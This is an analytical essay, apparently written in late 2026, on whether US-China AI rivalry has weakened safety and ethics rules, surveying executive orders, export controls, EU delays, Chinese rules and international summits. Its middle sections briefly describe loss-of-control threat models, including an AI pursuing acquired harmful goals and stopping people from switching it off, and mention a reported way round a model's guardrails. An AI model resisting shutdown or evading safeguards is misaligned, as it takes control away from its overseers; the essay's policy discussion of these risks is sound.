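Leopold Aschenbrenner believes being ahead allows a country to be cautious. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that superintelligence will do decades of military research in a few years. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with technology 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of a year or more in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that an authoritarian government with such a lead could make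 its rule permanent.

Aschenbrenner wants America to win without dropping safety, and argues that a healthy lead would let it give up some of that lead when necessary. He expects that developers may have to pause for six months at a critical moment, or devote much of their computing power to making sure they can control their systems. A country two years ahead could do this, but one only two months ahead would have "no margin at all for safety".

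The Oxford model partly supports Aschenbrenner, since a leader that is far enough ahead can be completely safe and still win. But luck determines the gap in that model, whereas Aschenbrenner wants the United States to widen it by trying harder, which China can do too. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that his talk of national security could be self-fulfilling.

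He calls the hope of an early safety treaty "fanciful" because the temptation to break it would be too great. Instead, he wants the United States to get ahead and then enforce safety on everyone else, as it did when it offered other countries help with civilian nuclear power if they gave up nuclear weapons. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, analyses a similar bargain mathematically. A leader shares some discoveries with a laggard, which agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Both sides may keep to the deal without anyone forcing them. But when the prize for winning is large, the deal works only if the gap between them is within certain limits, so a bigger lead isn't always better.

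Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is more open about the conflict. In a January 2026 essay, quoted in Futurism's *In Excelsis AI*, he wrote that building AI carefully is "in genuine tension" with the need for democracies to stay ahead of autocracies. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, his answer combines controls on chip exports with safety research and laws that make AI companies more transparent. The export controls are the important part of his case for leading because they would widen the gap by slowing China down, without requiring American labs to skip safety tests.

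Anthropic took the same position in a 2026 paper about what the rivalry might look like in 2028, writing that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment". The company would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competition, so its argument needs careful examination, but this interest doesn't make it wrong. A more serious problem is that export controls can increase the hostility that makes races dangerous.

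Amodei also thinks the goal of leading in AI doesn't justify every use of it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he believes democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Rendall and colleagues similarly warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator come to power in America.

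The case for leading is therefore different from the case for deregulation. A person can want the United States to stay ahead and also want strict rules for its AI companies, as Amodei does. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, attacks the case for deregulation in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums it up as the belief that countries can win first and tidy up later. For this to make sense, he argues, three things must all be true:

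- A country that gains a lead by dropping rules can keep it.
- Rules slow developers down enough to matter.
- Being first adds more to a country's security than hurried, lightly regulated AI takes away.

### Whether a lead lasts

Abiri's evidence that leads don't last comes mainly from Stanford University's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from competing models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. During 2024 the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 points to 1.6 on a mathematics test.

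China's best models are still some months behind, although those figures suggested that it was about to draw level. Part of the reason may be that test scores exaggerate how fast a follower is catching up. Once the best models get nearly everything right on a test, a weaker model can close the gap in scores while remaining well behind on harder tasks.

The American lead has therefore been short, but it has lasted longer than one would have expected from Abiri's numbers. Chinese labs keep matching what American labs could do some months earlier, but by then the American labs have advanced further. Chinese labs can catch up partly because progress is cheap to copy. Abiri reports that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, fell from $4.6 million to $450,000 in two years. He also cites DeepSeek, which spent about $6 million on training a model comparable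 to one that cost an American rival roughly $100 million, although DeepSeek's total development costs were probably much higher.

The United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and in 2024 it attracted $109 billion of private AI investment, compared with $9.3 billion for China. If advantages of that size have produced a lead of only months, dropping some safety rules is unlikely to extend it to years.

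One reply from defenders of racing is that a lead of a few months will be enough. Aschenbrenner thinks that once AI can do AI research, progress may become so fast that a few months separate roughly human-level systems from far superior ones. Past test scores can't rule this out, because he predicts a break from the past pattern. But his argument doesn't support deregulation. He believes American labs are so easy to spy on that China could steal their methods, or even finished models, so he wants strict security at the labs. That security would have to come first, and it would slow researchers down.

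The other reply is that a country's lead should be measured by adoption rather than capability. David Sacks holds that winning means getting the world to run on American technology. If he is right, a head start of a few months could become a much longer lead, because customers who have built their business on one supplier's system find it expensive to switch. Abiri mentions this possibility, but his figures don't measure it.

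A short lead is also a problem for those who want to use it for safety, because governments are often slow to act. A government that takes a year to decide on a pause can't use a six-month lead for one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello.

### Whether rules slow developers down

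Abiri argues that good rules often speed up innovation. Much of his evidence comes from outside AI, and some of it is weak. He cites an IBM report that common standards for tracking data cut by 58% the time the company needed to clear outside data for use. But IBM sells tools for AI governance, and a company adopting a standard because it saves time is little evidence about rules that companies resist. He also cites a survey on digital assets such as cryptocurrencies, in which 57% of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main thing that would make the market grow.

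His example from British finance is better. Since the mid-2010s the financial regulator has run a "sandbox", where companies try out new products under supervision. Researchers found that companies in it raised 15% more money. The sandbox also cut the time to approval by 40% compared with the standard process. That is a good argument for quick and helpful regulators, though it also implies that the standard process was slow.

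American drug regulation shows that safety reviews can become much faster without being abandoned. The regulator took a median of 26.6 months to review a new drug before a 1992 law introduced fees from drug companies to pay for reviews. In the decade to 2022, it took about 9.9 months and approved more drugs. But even a ten-month wait before each release could use up America's entire current lead in AI. Abiri himself accepts that bad rules do harm. He notes that the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 crash, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest.

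In a race, though, the length of a delay matters less than the difference between the two sides' delays. If both countries make developers wait three months, neither loses ground. China imposed binding rules on generative AI in 2023, including security assessments before release. Baidu had to keep its chatbot Ernie off the market for about six months while officials assessed it, though later models got through in weeks, once the paperwork was standard. Yet when David Sacks later defended the repeal of Biden's order on AI, he complained that it had held American companies back "without asking whether China would do the same", and added that China obviously would not.

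China has rules for chatbots, so it is wrong to picture the race as one between careful Americans and an unregulated China. The rules do not closely match the safety tests that Western critics want, since one of their purposes is to make chatbots conform to "core socialist values". Beijing dropped some of the stricter parts of its draft before issuing the final rules, which suggests that its officials also worry about slowing their companies down.

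How much a rule slows developers down depends on what it requires. A long approval process would be a serious setback for a country with a small lead. A duty to publish test results or report accidents would cause much less delay, because the company can keep working in the meantime. The claim that rules slow developers down is therefore a good reason to choose rules that cause less delay, but not to go without rules.

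### Whether going faster makes a country safer

Even a lasting lead would not be worth having if dropping rules to get it left the country in more danger, and Abiri argues that it would. He considers three periods, taken from Amodei's 2023 testimony to the US Senate. In the near term he expects more cyberattacks and mass-produced falsehoods. After that he fears AI that helps small groups make biological weapons, and eventually AI that nobody can control. Because capabilities spread within months, a country that races ahead without safeguards soon gives its enemies the same dangerous tools.

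But if capabilities spread this quickly, safeguards on American models won't protect Americans for long either, since a terrorist can use a model from somewhere else. Evidence of this rapid spread therefore weakens the case for some national rules as well as the case for racing.

Abiri's argument is stronger for rules that work no matter who built the AI. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check each order for dangerous sequences, whichever country's model helped design them. Scrapping these checks would make a country's people less safe without speeding up its AI development.

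Rendall and colleagues object to racing itself, with or without deregulation, and name three dangers. The first is that the United States could lose. Because a country that doesn't race can also be overtaken, this danger counts against racing only if, as they fear, an American race would provoke China into joining in. The United States would then be creating a competitor that might beat it.

The second danger is war. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but they have no reliable way to measure a rival's AI, so both sides in a crisis might expect to win. A race would also tempt governments to hand machines more military decisions, perhaps including nuclear ones. A country that thought its rival was about to gain total superiority might attack while it still could. Rendall and colleagues are cautious about this last possibility, since many leaders would dismiss superintelligence as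 science fiction and two nuclear powers have strong reasons not to bomb each other's data centres. They worry more that a race would worsen an existing dispute, above all the one over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

The third danger is that people could lose control of AI. Developers train their systems by rewarding the behaviour they want, but they can't be sure what goals the systems have acquired. A system much more capable than its makers could pursue a harmful goal and stop people from switching it off. Rendall and colleagues argue that unsafe superintelligence is quicker and easier to build than safe superintelligence, and that a race would leave less time to learn to tell them apart. This is their strongest argument, because losing control would harm the winner too. Its strength depends on how likely such a failure is, and experts disagree about that.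 In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would appear by 2043.

Aschenbrenner also takes that danger seriously, and sees it as a reason to get ahead. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan depends on several things going right. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking. Washington would then have to make Beijing accept its safety rules, or overthrow the Chinese government without intolerable losses. Washington would also have to care enough about safety to use its lead for it, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. Their last point is the most damaging, because a lead gives a country time for caution only if its government wants to be cautious. A government that has spent years telling voters that speed matters most will find it hard to announce a pause.

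Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared several paths, including a government-run American race for control of AI and a continuation of today's light regulation. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and they prefer an international system that could halt dangerous development. They rated the national race as a high risk for war, loss of control and locking in bad government, but a low risk for misuse by terrorists and criminals, since a single project could keep its models out of their reach. They rated light regulation as a lower risk for war, a higher risk for misuse and an equally high risk for loss of control.

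The ratings are only the judgement of two researchers, but both oppose racing, and even they think a tightly controlled race would have one real safety benefit. A country that tries to win by leaving its companies alone would lose that benefit.

Rendall and colleagues would prefer countries to share what they learn about safety. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a selfish reason to help the other avoid it. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

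Sharing safety methods could backfire. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a model in which making a technology safer can tempt states to use more powerful and dangerous versions of it, much as a driver with better brakes may go faster. The effect is weaker between bitter enemies because they are already less cautious. The case for sharing safety methods with China is therefore strongest if the rivalry is as fierce as advocates of racing believe.

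## What have governments done to their AI safety and ethics rules in the name of competition?

In January 2025 President Trump revoked the main American executive order on AI safety and ethics. In June 2026 his administration was deciding when two American companies could release their newest models. Officials defended both actions as good for America's position in the world.

Britain, the European Union and China have also changed their rules. For each change, it helps to know the old rule, its replacement, and whether officials mentioned foreign competitors in the document. A mention doesn't prove that rivalry was the motive, but where officials gave other reasons and named no rival, attributing the change to competition requires further evidence.

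### The repeal of Biden's order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It set broad safety, security and civil rights requirements, according to AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179*. Companies that trained the largest models had to tell the government about them and share their safety test results. Federal agencies had to look for ways AI could lead to discrimination, for example in housing and public benefits. Most of the order applied to agencies. It placed only two main kinds of regulation on AI and cloud-computing companies, according to the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

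Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148 (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). The lettering shows that Biden's order was 59th on a list of measures to repeal, most of which had nothing to do with AI. In the opening of Order 14148, Trump complained about diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", but did not mention AI or foreign competition.

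Trump brought in competition three days later, with Order 14179. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It named no foreign country and created no new safety duties, and the word "safe" appears only in the title of the order he had just repealed. Officials had to check everything agencies had done under Biden against the goal of dominance. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any measure that stood in its way, and grant exemptions until they could.

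In its database of AI policies, the OECD (2026) describes Trump's order as a "fundamental reorientation" away from managing risk and towards competition. That is fair, but Trump had another motive. He also wrote in the order that AI must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The Republican platform of 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's order because it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". A president could have repealed it for these reasons without any interest in China.

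Some of the ethics rules survived. Order 14179 gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda, on how agencies use AI and how they buy it. The new memorandum on use, M-25-21 of April 2025, dropped Biden's instructions on algorithmic discrimination but still requires agencies to test a high-impact system before using it, keep people in charge of it, and offer a way to appeal. So someone who loses a benefit because of government software still has, at least on paper, a right to challenge the decision.

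### Two safety institutes with new names

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models, but gave it no power to block them. The institute's early plans included research on weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control, as well as on AI's effects on society.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in a speech quoted by the think tank ORF Middle East that the institute would not be "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". It continued to work on the most dangerous risks, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. Ministers justified the change by citing economic growth and the risk that criminals and hostile states might misuse AI. They did not present it as a way to overtake another country.

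In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* noted at the time. The institute's first director had already left, after Executive Order 14179. The department made foreign competition part of CAISI's work, telling it to assess the AI systems of America's adversaries, resist foreign governments' regulation of American technology, and secure American dominance of international standards. CAISI also kept the job of testing whether models could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. Competition gave officials a new reason to test for safety, though mainly the safety of rivals' products. That autumn CAISI published tests of DeepSeek's models and reported that they were less capable than American ones and easier to misuse.

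ORF Middle East counts bias as a safety issue, so it concludes that both countries gave up safety for security. If bias is instead classed as ethics, as it usually is, the governments kept most of their safety work, and Britain dropped an ethical question. The think tank plausibly suggests that a government in a hurry might choose security because officials can improve it quickly by enforcing existing cybersecurity and data protection rules. Agreeing on what counts as fair can take years of consultation, as it did for the EU's AI Act.

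### The federal risk framework

The next change affected only ethics. The July 2025 Action Plan included an instruction to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary framework published in January 2023. The framework listed fairness, "with harmful bias managed", among the features of trustworthy AI.

Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's guide, sums up the plan's methods as deregulation, permitting, procurement and export control, "to ensure American domination of AI technologies". But the administration defended the instruction to NIST by arguing that government policy should not interfere with free speech, rather than by citing competition. In the same part of the plan, it asked for research into whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points, so it still cared about political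 bias.

The framework is voluntary, so the instruction removed no legal duty. It may still matter because companies and foreign governments use NIST's documents as a starting point for their own rules. Companies could still check their software for bias, but they would have less official guidance on how to do it.

### The attack on state laws

Competition with China played a much bigger part in the argument over state laws. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records that the ban's supporters warned the United States would lose the AI arms race to China without it. The House offered no federal rules in exchange. The ban would have covered state laws on both dangerous models and biased hiring software.

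The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, but only if everything in it concerns the budget. To get round this rule, the Senate Commerce Committee made certain broadband funds conditional on states complying with the ban. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Talk of China, which people in Washington complain can win almost anything, had not persuaded them to keep it.

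In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on testing powerful models. Legislators responded with bills that relied less on legal liability and more on transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and a bill in Michigan would all make large developers publish their plans for assessing and reducing serious risks. California and New York passed theirs before the end of 2025. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus around such plans, even though the federal government opposed the states' efforts.

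Trump tried again to block state AI laws in December 2025 with Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). In its opening sentence, he ties American leadership in AI to national and economic security and to "dominance across many domains". He then describes a race with adversaries that he says American companies can win only without cumbersome regulation. Because a president can't cancel a state law by order, he told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened again to withhold broadband money. He also told his advisers to draft a law for Congress that would override the states' AI laws but leave their child-safety rules alone.

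His example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force AI models to give false answers. He justified the order in general by the need to compete, but its most prominent target was this ethics law. The order did not obviously deter states. By November 2026 California had proposed emergency shutdowns for AI systems and independent monitors inside laboratories, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

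### Safety controls return

Until April 2026, the US administration had spent months dismissing worries about AI and national security, and had engaged with the issue mainly by trying to override state safety laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in the administration's attitude from Anthropic's announcement that month of Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

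The White House drafted an order under which companies could give the government up to 90 days to examine their most powerful models before release. Trump pulled an earlier version of the order amid concerns that it could hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The revised order he signed on 2 June cut the limit to 30 days. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey, a lobbyist who used to advise Vice President Vance, called it "a minor win for the tech industry".

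This is the clearest American example of how competition can weaken a safety measure. The same administration wrote both versions within weeks of each other, and the reported reason for the delay was fear of falling behind. The effect was modest, though, because the scheme was voluntary from the start and 30 days was more than the government had before.

The order itself is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works in three steps:

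1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber-attacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

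Trump justified this as a way to protect American systems and stop "theft by adversaries", though he named no country. He again cited America's "global AI dominance", and he ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Trump's scheme only loosely resembles the mandatory one he had revoked, though PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* likens the two. Biden required companies to report on their own tests, but did not ask for the model itself or for time to study it before release. Trump's scheme gives the government more access, but only to models from companies that agree to take part.

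### When voluntary became compulsory

Cooksey had noted a fear in the industry that a voluntary system would become mandatory. That fear looked well founded on 12 June, ten days after the signing, when the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic requiring a licence before any foreigner could have access to its Mythos and Fable models. The rule covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that another American company had alerted officials to a way round the models' guardrails that would let users find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

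On 26 June Lutnick let some trusted organisations use Mythos again. On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic on 30 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a fragile truce. OpenAI got approval for a full release about a week later.

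Rivalry is more explicit in Lutnick's letter than in any of Trump's orders. One of the letter's two legal grounds was the risk that a model would reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Reuters, in Aaj News, 2026) gives the same worry as the reason for Washington's closer oversight of new models in general. Fear of foreign rivals led a government that disliked regulation to impose the strictest control the US has ever placed on an AI model.

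Lutnick's stated reasons may not fully explain his motive. Export law gave him power only if he could point to a foreign danger, so his grounds partly reflect what the law required. The rule also went far beyond the danger he cited, since it was meant to keep the model from Russian spies but required a licence for Canadians too. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent", and one Anthropic customer with staff in Canada has sued. Some critics suspect a grudge, because the Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February.

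Opponents of limits on model releases could also cite competition. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies develop and sell competing models.

### What the new controls leave out

Security fears revived safety controls, but only for some dangers. The June order defines covered models by how well they can hack. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that resisted its makers' attempts to switch it off, would not be covered unless it was also good at cyber-attacks.

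The June order does not address ethical issues such as bias, privacy or the right to appeal. One reason is that a government that views AI as its intelligence services do will look for dangers that foreign adversaries can exploit. A foreign army can use a model's hacking skills against Americans, but it gains nothing when an American company's software unfairly rejects job applicants. The order also covers only the most capable models, and much of the software that screens job applicants or benefit claims is too simple to qualify.

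Congress can still pass ethics rules when the victims are easy to picture. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours. The law had support from both parties and had little to do with competition between countries.

The new controls also weaken accountability, which is one of the things AI ethics is supposed to protect. The administration finished its framework for reviewing models in early August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group Protect Democracy has sued to obtain it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.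 Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that officials could quietly give one political party early access to a powerful model and refuse it to the other. He has no evidence that they have done so, but nobody can check. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish the export letter either.

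The security services have since gained a larger role. In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). By early December it had given developers of the most advanced models until the end of the year to hire outside safety auditors.

### Three bills in Congress

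A new president can revoke executive orders on the first day in office, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI, so lasting rules have to come from Congress. In September 2026 the two parties were still far from agreement and Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. None is law, but all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

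The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, is the strictest on releases. It would require developers to get approval before releasing advanced models, which would turn the administration's improvised practice into law. Schiff's office presented it as a way to oversee "the most dangerous" AI development, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to other people. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

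The FRONTIER Act prescribes the least, and its history shows how quickly opinion changed. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July with support from both parties. Its requirements include independent audits and reports of serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte wanted uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state laws, and promised that the bill would keep the United States "the global leader in AI". In November Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a revised version that sets a federal minimum and lets states go further. It also covers the risk that AI will build more powerful successors.

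None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. In July, overriding them was still the usual condition for a federal safety law. Bullock thought a different proposal, the Great American AI Act, had the best safety rules of any federal bill so far but would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. If Congress now passes a safety law without that condition, state ethics laws will survive too, even though the three bills are mainly about catastrophic risks.

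### Delay in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers both safety and ethics. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under it since August 2025, and those with the most powerful models must assess and reduce large-scale risks. Companies that sell systems for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, schooling, credit and policing, must check their data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible.

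These high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them in a package called the Digital Omnibus. By late April 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments were broadly aligned on new dates, according to The Framework (2026), a policy newsletter. Most high-risk uses would get until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices, would get until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The duties on general-purpose models were already in force.

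The delay therefore affects ethics most, much as the American changes do. It also affects safety, because the high-risk list includes AI that helps run power and water supplies, and a fault in a medical device is a safety problem. The Commission also proposed to let companies process more sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, which could improve fairness with some loss of privacy.

The Commission wanted a delay mainly because the technical standards showing companies how to comply were late and several countries had not yet chosen the authorities to enforce the rules. But it also wanted simpler rules to make European companies more competitive, and in its AI strategy of April 2025 it had set out to make Europe "a global leader in Artificial Intelligence". The late standards don't explain why the Commission also wanted to cut other duties, such as the requirement that companies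 train their staff to understand AI. Competitiveness is the better explanation, though European politicians were complaining about red tape long before anyone worried about an AI race.

European officials were also worried about dangerous models. The day before Trump signed his June order, the Commission confirmed a deal with Anthropic for access to Mythos.

### China's rules since 2023

China has more AI rules than it did in 2023, so competition doesn't always lead governments to loosen them. That year's Interim Measures on generative AI require security assessments, and also require companies to take steps to prevent discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, belief, sex and age. Under ethics review rules that came into force in December 2023, universities, research institutes and companies that do ethically sensitive work on AI must set up a review committee. The riskiest projects, such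 as systems that can sway public opinion, also need a second review by outside experts.

Since September 2025, China has also required services to label AI-generated text, pictures, sound and video. Some labels must be visible or audible, while others are hidden in the file, where social media platforms must check for them. Biden's order, by contrast, had asked American agencies for guidance on marking AI content.

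China has also shown signs of loosening its rules. The government softened the 2023 measures before issuing them, and exempted AI that companies develop without offering it to the public. The State Council put a general AI law on its list of planned legislation in 2023 and 2024, then left it off in 2025. Fear of slowing Chinese companies down would explain both decisions, but so would a weak economy, and officials did not name the United States as the reason.

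China's example only slightly weakens the claim that rivalry must produce a race to the bottom. Scott describes a model that combines central control with fast industrial growth. Rules that help the Communist Party control what people read are useful to it whatever other countries do, so it has a reason to keep them that Western governments lack. China's labels and ethics committees may also protect the public, but they provide little evidence about whether the government would keep a rule that slowed its companies down and did nothing for its own power.

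### The changes compared

| Change | Safety | Ethics | Foreign competition in the document? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: repeal of Biden's order, then Order 14179 (January 2025) | Loosened | Loosened, though appeals against federal agencies' AI survived | Not in the repeal; "global AI dominance" in Order 14179 |
| UK: institute renamed (February 2025) | Unchanged | Loosened: bias left its remit | No; growth and security |
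| US: institute renamed (June 2025) | Mostly unchanged | Mostly unchanged | Yes |
| US: Action Plan (July 2025) | Tightened slightly, through new research | Loosened | Yes, but not as the reason for changing the risk framework |
| US: Order 14365 against state laws (December 2025) | Unchanged so far; state laws under threat | Unchanged so far; state laws under threat | Yes |
| US: June order and export controls (2026) | Tightened, mainly for hacking | Unchanged; secrecy reduced accountability | Yes; China and Russia in the grounds for the export controls |
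| US: three bills (December 2026) | Would tighten | Largely unchanged | Yes, from the FRONTIER Act's first sponsor |
| EU: proposed delay to the AI Act (position in April 2026) | Unchanged for general-purpose models; loosened for some products | Loosened | Competitiveness, alongside late standards |
| China: generative AI, ethics review and labelling (2023–2025) | Tightened | Tightened, along with censorship | No rival named |

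## Has rivalry prevented countries from agreeing on AI safety?

A government that fears falling behind in AI can try to persuade its rival to accept the same rules instead of loosening its own. Governments have tried this at four international AI summits since 2023 and, since September 2026, in direct talks between the United States and China. They have jointly signed several documents, but the documents require very little of anyone.

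### From Bletchley to New Delhi

| Summit | Who signed the main text | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers from 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | Refused | Refused | Signed |
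| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations | Signed | Signed | Signed |

Britain called the first summit to discuss the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The countries that signed its declaration put safety first, warning that such models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and dealt more briefly with fairness, bias and privacy. More than 100 campaign groups, unions and experts had complained beforehand that the organisers were neglecting people whom AI was already harming. The countries promised little beyond research and further meetings, though they backed a scientific report on AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. On the second day a smaller group, which included the United States but not China, agreed that governments should help to test new models before release.

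In Seoul the hosts put innovation and inclusion on the agenda alongside safety. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, made the most specific promises. They undertook to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. Ministers agreed to work on similar thresholds, for example for models that could help someone make chemical weapons. China took part in the ministers' talks but didn't sign their agreement. Rivalry may have contributed, since the leaders of ten countries and the EU had just issued a separate declaration about protecting "democratic values", which made the process look as if it were meant for American allies.

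France renamed its meeting the AI Action Summit and devoted much of it to investment, jobs and AI for public services. At least on paper, the agenda also shifted from safety towards ethics. Signatories called for inclusive, ethical and sustainable AI and wrote little about catastrophes.

Vice President JD Vance told the other leaders in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, objected to European rules on American technology companies, and advised countries against buying cheap technology from authoritarian governments. The White House gave no detailed reason for refusing to sign, so his speech is the closest available explanation.

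Britain gave almost the opposite reason for not signing. A spokesman for the prime minister said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal well enough with the harder questions of national security. He denied that Britain was following Washington, but this is hard to judge because Britain also wanted good relations with the new American administration. The complaint about security is consistent with ministers' decision days later to rename the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

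By the time of India's AI Impact Summit, "safe and trusted AI" was one of seven themes, which also included skills, science and access to computing power. The United States, Britain and China all endorsed the summit's voluntary declaration. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, led the American delegation and said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, but he could sign the declaration because it didn't include any.

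Rivalry seems to affect what governments dare to put into an agreement more than whether they sign one. If rivalry between the United States and China were the main obstacle, the two would probably have taken opposite sides every time, but both signed at Bletchley and New Delhi, where nobody asked them to limit what they built. They did take opposite sides in Seoul and Paris, though in Paris most of Vance's complaints were about European regulation, and China was willing to sign the text he rejected.

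### Why rivals can still cooperate

Two governments that distrust each other can still cooperate on dangers that threaten both. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought such cooperation was possible on AI that escapes human control and on terrorists' use of AI, though they disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was.

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety while both went on building missiles. Washington gave Moscow information about permissive action links, and the two countries set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. In a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, each promised to tell the other immediately if an accident or an unauthorised act might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war, and to do all it could to make the weapon harmless. Each also promised to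 give notice before firing test missiles beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

Countries find it harder to share safety methods for AI than for nuclear weapons. A lock on a warhead doesn't make the warhead more powerful, but some AI safety methods also make a better product, so sharing them can help a rival. Limits on building AI are even harder to agree on, because countries would be tempted to cheat.

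Agreeing to report accidents is easier. A government gains little by hiding a runaway model that might spread to its own networks, although it may want to avoid embarrassment or conceal how capable the model was. Accident alerts are therefore a sensible first step for two rivals, and the United States and China have started with them.

### The Washington summit of September 2026

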